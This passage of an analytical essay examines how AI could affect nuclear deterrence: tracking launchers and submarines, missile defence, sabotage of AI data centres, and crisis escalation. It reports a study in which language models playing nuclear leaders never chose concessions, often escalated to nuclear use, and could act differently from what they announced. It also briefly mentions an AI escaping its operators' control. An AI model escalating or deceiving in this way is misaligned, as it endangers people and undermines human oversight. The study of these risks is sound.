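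None of this protects launchers parked at their bases. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases in peacetime. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because the attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. China could respond by keeping some armed launchers on the move at all times, but it would have to hand warheads to the military. Kristensen and colleagues think that unlikely in normal times, given Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers.

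Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic waves. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and is full of other noise. Submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI might pick out a faint trace by combining sonar, magnetic measurements and satellite images of the wakes that submarines sometimes leave on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale adds satellite-mounted lasers, which could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would detect a submarine only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

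Today's drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate covertly over long distances. Searching the oceans for submarines would take an enormous number of them, some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in protected waters near home. An American submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous for an attacker.

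The historical evidence is mixed. Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open Atlantic, whereas American ones sail directly into deep water. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think American submarines were vulnerable.

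*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, presents a scenario, not a forecast, in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. Faster research would not make seawater transparent to radar, but the scenario shows how a defender could be stuck with submarines designed to hide from much less capable sensors.

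### Cutting off orders and stopping missiles

An attacker could try to prevent anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, rather than attack the weapons themselves. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to destroy. Winter-Levy thinks AI could do the most damage through cyberattacks on early-warning systems or communications. Delaying a response by even a few minutes might give the attacker time to destroy more launchers. But the attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because an intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack. A simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the secret system.

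Governments have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership appeared to be gone. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect more governments to consider such systems, or to let more people order a launch, if AI makes their leaders easier to kill. They warn that both measures would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

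Launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before any land, would save missiles in silos from an accurate strike. It would also make a false alarm far more dangerous. Pimpale doubts it would always work, because missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response.

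The remaining method is to shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting, by Pimpale's figures. If 30 single-warhead missiles survived, and the United States fired two interceptors at 14 of the warheads and one at each of the other 16, about ten warheads would still get through. This assumes the missiles carry no decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors.

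Pimpale thinks AI could make a far larger missile shield affordable, including about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, one side can add missiles for much less than the other spends to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage seems to shift to the defender.

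But most orbiting interceptors are on the wrong side of the Earth at any given moment. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. A shield of that size might stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not a full salvo.

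The same ratio weakens the argument about cost. Suppose a first strike destroys 95% of a rival's missiles. The rival can expect one more missile to survive for every 20 it adds, at a cost of $20 million. Stopping that extra missile as part of a salvo would take another 1,600 interceptors, which would cost $160 million even at the lower price. A rival could also deliver a bomb without a missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo said to have a range of thousands of miles. Adding missiles is safer than automating retaliation, but it is expensive, and the other side is likely to add missiles too.

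### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" to describe an advantage that falls short of a strategic monopoly. A state with this advantage could overpower rivals with drones or cyberweapons, but the rivals' nuclear deterrents would remain intact. Goldstein and Salib think such a state might win proxy wars all over the world and still not dare to invade a nuclear power. Winter-Levy gives the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its wealth but have had little success in forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes.

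*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is less optimistic about how long this protection would last. It predicts that nuclear weapons would mainly give countries more time, which China could use because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little AI, so it might become too poor and backward to compete even if nobody attacked it. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

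Pimpale and the two interviewees disagree mostly about Russia and China, and partly about timing. Winter-Levy says the important question is whether AI progress becomes military advantage faster than rivals adapt. Pimpale expects a country to need two to five years to go from a sufficient AI lead to a disarming capability, probably in the 2030s. AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so the software could be ready sooner. Better analysis of existing satellite data could make launchers easier to track without the rival noticing. But a rival would see thousands of satellites or interceptors being built, and would have time to build decoys and more missiles. A short period of vulnerability is therefore easiest to imagine for mobile launchers, but a disarming strike on Russia or China would also have to deal with submarines.

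How quickly anyone could build the hardware depends heavily on cost. Pimpale predicts that AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper by automating office work and engineering, citing the financial accounts of two rocket companies. These companies spend 28–48% of their budgets on research, 21–22% on administration and 31–51% on production. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold saving, production costs, which include materials and manual work, would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale expects components to become much cheaper too, and military products to offer larger savings than commercial ones. Even so, a tenfold saving looks optimistic without robots to do the manual work.

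Lalwani and Winter-Levy put more weight on certainty. They ask whether a president would believe an AI system's output showing the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would then risk American cities on a plan that nobody could test. Wohlstetter warned defenders not to confuse their own uncertainty with the attacker's, and his warning applies here. Chinese officials may not know how well American AI can track their launchers, but their uncertainty will not deter a president who has seen convincing results.

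There is also disagreement about whether an attacker needs certainty. Most academic theorists think destroying 90% of an arsenal would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. Pimpale adds that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to strike.

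In the earlier example, in which the loss from retaliation is 1,000 times the gain from attacking, an attacker with a 90% chance of complete success faces a 10% chance of retaliation, 100 times the threshold for deterrence. But if the attacker's leader also sees a 10% chance of suffering the same destruction by waiting, the threshold rises to just over 10%, and attacking looks slightly better than waiting. A leader who expects war might therefore attack with much less than the near-certainty of success that one confident of peace would need.

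A government that expects to lose its deterrent also has a reason to act beforehand. Pimpale suggests that it could sabotage the leading state's AI, but only before the lead becomes overwhelming. It could also negotiate limits on satellites, interceptors or computing power for military research, though the leading state would have little reason to accept them. Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believe their forces may become vulnerable, long before a disarming strike is possible. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues that the more confident nuclear powers are that they could retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

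## Keeping an AI crisis from becoming a nuclear war

Two governments that can both retaliate after a first strike may still end up in a nuclear war that neither wants. Under MAIM, such a war could begin with the sabotage of an AI project. Suppose Chinese military hackers plant code that wrecks the cooling system of an American data centre where a company is training a new model. The training run stops, but nobody is hurt. A week later, investigators find the code and Washington blames China. The data centre also runs logistics software for the US military, which the hackers may not have known.

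### Why the sabotage might look safe

Glenn Snyder argued in a 1965 essay that a secure nuclear balance could make smaller conflicts more likely. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel free to start a smaller conflict. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the next year Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir. India drove them out but kept its own forces on its side of the dividing line. Nuclear weapons may have both made the attack look safe and limited India's response.

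In the example, officials in Beijing could reason that no president would risk American cities over a cooling system. MAIM depends on this reasoning, because a threat of sabotage is believable only if the saboteur expects to avoid serious retaliation. But American officials could reason the same way about shutting down part of China's power grid in return, so each side would be counting on the other to stop escalating.

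### Brinkmanship and the fear of being struck first

Washington could not believably threaten to launch nuclear missiles over a data centre. Schelling described a more believable threat, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". One side takes a step that might lead to war through an accident or a misunderstanding, so neither side fully controls the outcome. Brinkmanship means deliberately creating such a risk so that the other side gives way first. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope on which anyone might slip, rather than the sharp edge of a cliff. For example, the United States might send warships close to the Chinese coast, where a collision or a nervous captain could start a fight.

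The formula B/(B + C), which gave the threshold for deterrence, also gives the largest risk of war that a government should accept to get its way. This assumes that backing down is worth 0 and that standing firm works unless war breaks out. If getting its way is worth 10 and war is worth −1,000, the government should accept a risk of up to about 1%. If it thinks national survival is at stake and values getting its way at 500, with war still at −1,000, it should accept up to 33%.

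In many crises, one side cares much less than the other and backs down early. A crisis over superintelligence might not work like that. If China sabotages the project because it thinks the winner will dominate the world, the United States may protect the project for the same reason. Both could then escalate a long way before either backed down.

Schelling also described the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", using the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has this fear.

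Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if its rival struck first, and 60 if it struck first itself, because the rival would retaliate. If it thinks the rival will strike with probability q, its expected damage from waiting is 100q, so striking first makes sense only if q is above 0.6. If new sensors made its first strike more effective and reduced the damage from retaliation to 20, it would strike at any q above 0.2. Forces that can survive an attack keep this threshold high.

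The discovery of the sabotage would make each side more suspicious that the other was preparing to attack. American officials would wonder whether the hackers were preparing for a larger attack. Chinese officials, seeing American forces go on alert, would wonder whether the United States might be planning one too.

### How the same act could look different

The strategist Herman Kahn set out the best-known escalation ladder in *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs, from a crisis that is mostly for show to "spasm" war, in which both sides fire everything they have. Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups. Both sides would notice if either crossed a threshold, so each threshold is a natural place to stop. The "no nuclear use" threshold comes after rung 20. The "central sanctuary" threshold comes after rung 25, and beyond it attacks reach the superpowers' homelands.

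The sabotage is hard to place on this ladder. Its method resembles rung 8, "harassing acts of violence", but it destroyed equipment on American soil, which puts it past the central sanctuary threshold and therefore above a local nuclear war. Kahn could place attacks on the homeland that high because they would have needed bombers or missiles, but hackers can carry one out at the start of a crisis.

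The two governments could disagree about almost every step that followed:

| Step | What the side taking it may intend | How the other side may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hackers map the data centre's network | Ordinary spying | Preparation for a wider attack |
| Their code wrecks the cooling system | A limited warning about a dangerous project | A physical attack on the American homeland |
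| The military's logistics software fails | Nothing, because it is a side effect | An attempt to slow American forces before an invasion of Taiwan |
| The United States disperses its bombers and sends more submarines to sea | Protecting its ability to retaliate | Preparation for a first strike |
| China mounts stored warheads on its missiles | Protecting its ability to retaliate | Preparation for a nuclear attack |

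The military alerts are the most dangerous steps, because a country protecting its nuclear forces does many of the same things as one preparing to use them. China might want to explain that it meant only to stop one training run, but it cannot do so while denying the attack.

### Three ways AI adds to the danger

AI could leave leaders less time to decide. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes, and he settled on a naval blockade only after several days of argument. If AI lets a rival find targets and plan attacks in minutes, a president may feel unable to wait for days. AI could also give people longer to think by sorting intelligence faster. But a government gains little from this if it fears that its rival will use the same speed to strike sooner.

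Another danger is entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or sites. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an attacker trying to destroy conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missile launches, so a rival that blinded them to win a conventional battle would also weaken America's warning of a nuclear attack.

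AI could extend this problem to commercial data centres. In the example, the hackers disrupted only logistics. If the building had also processed data for nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures that govern nuclear forces), the same code would have looked like the start of a disarming strike. The United States could keep its nuclear systems out of shared data centres and tell China so. But China would have trouble checking this, and if the United States gave it a list of buildings to avoid, China could use the list to choose targets.

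AI could also give leaders false information, or true information that they trust too much. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. But if leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, they would conclude that the same alarm has about a 91% chance of being real. They could then start a war over a false alarm that officers would normally dismiss.

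In September 1983, when US-Soviet tensions were high, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. An officer might lack such an independent reason for doubt if an AI system had already combined all the evidence into a single confident assessment.

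### The Chinese ship

American forces may have come close to acting on such an assessment in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the military and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

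The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, which summarised CNN's story. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then also used AI to write the report.

The military planned to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources described armed personnel preparing to board it, and one of them and a third source said military planes were in the air. According to the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the report more closely just before the operation, discovered that AI had helped produce it, found the mistake, and called the operation off.

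CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check how close the US came to boarding the ship. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

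If the account is right, people were in charge throughout. An analyst wrote the report and officers planned the operation, yet they came close to boarding a nuclear power's ship because of a chatbot's mistake. They avoided it because somebody had time to ask where the claim came from, but a leader responding to a missile warning might have only minutes.

### Simulated crises between language models

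AI advisers might also recommend escalation even when their facts are right. To see how language models reason in a nuclear crisis, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The scenarios included tests of an alliance, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival.

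On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder, running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and it told only that model.

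Payne found that at least one side made nuclear threats or raised its nuclear alert in every game. The models also often went further:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached strategic nuclear threats or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took a side 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the figures for all-out war represent one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a lower step both times, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" carries this danger, because a player who stops just short of disaster can still reach it by accident.

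Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. This fits poorly with deterrence theory, which holds that credibility makes threats work. Part of the reason is probably that no model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. If a player never concedes, a credible threat cannot make it comply but can give it a reason to strike first.

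GPT-5.2 was also more likely to escalate when a game had a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in all of its games with a deadline and in 17% of those without one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. A government that expected its rival to reach superintelligence within months would also face a deadline.

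These results are better evidence about AI advisers than about presidents, because the models had no cities to lose, no colleagues to argue with and no public to answer to, and the game declared a winner. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. Models released since Payne's study might play differently, but a general who asked one of the three he tested for options in a crisis might have received none that involved concessions.

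### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement concerns the final decision and doesn't stop either country from using AI to detect missiles, choose targets or advise the person who decides. It would not have applied to the report about the Chinese ship.

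Presidents Trump and Xi went on to discuss AI more broadly in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents. The name is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if a dispute over a data centre led to a confrontation at sea.

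It is uncertain whether the dialogue has met. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams had discussed AI alongside trade before the summit. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as planning the "next exchange" for November, or by November in the American version. On 11 November, Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue, which could mean a formal session or only an announcement.

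Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described an understanding that covers more than nuclear weapons. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is narrower and would leave many smaller decisions to machines, including some that could start a crisis. This is an American official's account, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

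Even the broader version might require only that a person approve the decision. A president with five minutes and a one-page AI summary can formally decide, but has little basis for disagreeing with the summary. To have real control, the president would need time, access to the evidence behind the summary, a source independent of that AI system, and officials willing to say that the summary may be wrong. In the ship incident, the planned boarding would have satisfied Bessent's rule whether or not anyone had checked the report.

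Governments also have a reason to keep less human control over nuclear weapons than they promise. Payne mentions experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less power to hold back. Schelling made a similar argument about an army that burns the bridge behind it to show its enemy that it can't retreat. But a government that relied on automation in this way would also give up the chance for people to notice a false alarm.

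### Comparison with the Cold War

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the September agreements to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. It argues that the agreements are not arms control because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they contain no means of verification or enforcement.

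The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several such measures. They set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In 1972 they agreed on rules for warships operating near each other, and in 1988 they promised at least 24 hours' notice before test launches of long-range missiles. These measures made it easier to tell an accident or a test from an attack, though none of them limited the size of either country's arsenal.

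These promises were easier to check than promises about AI. A captain can see whether another ship is following the rules, and satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a general thought for an hour before approving a target or only glanced at a screen. Countries could in principle allow inspections, as they did for military exercises in Europe under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, but inspecting a command centre would reveal more than watching troops in a field.

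The incident channel would be most useful for an accident, such as an AI system that escaped its operators' control and began attacking foreign networks. The country responsible could warn its rival and give it technical evidence that the attack was unintended. In the case of the wrecked cooling system, China would have to confess or lie about the sabotage, and the United States might not believe a denial even if it were true. But China could still use the channel to say that it was not preparing its missiles for launch, and American satellites could partly check that claim.
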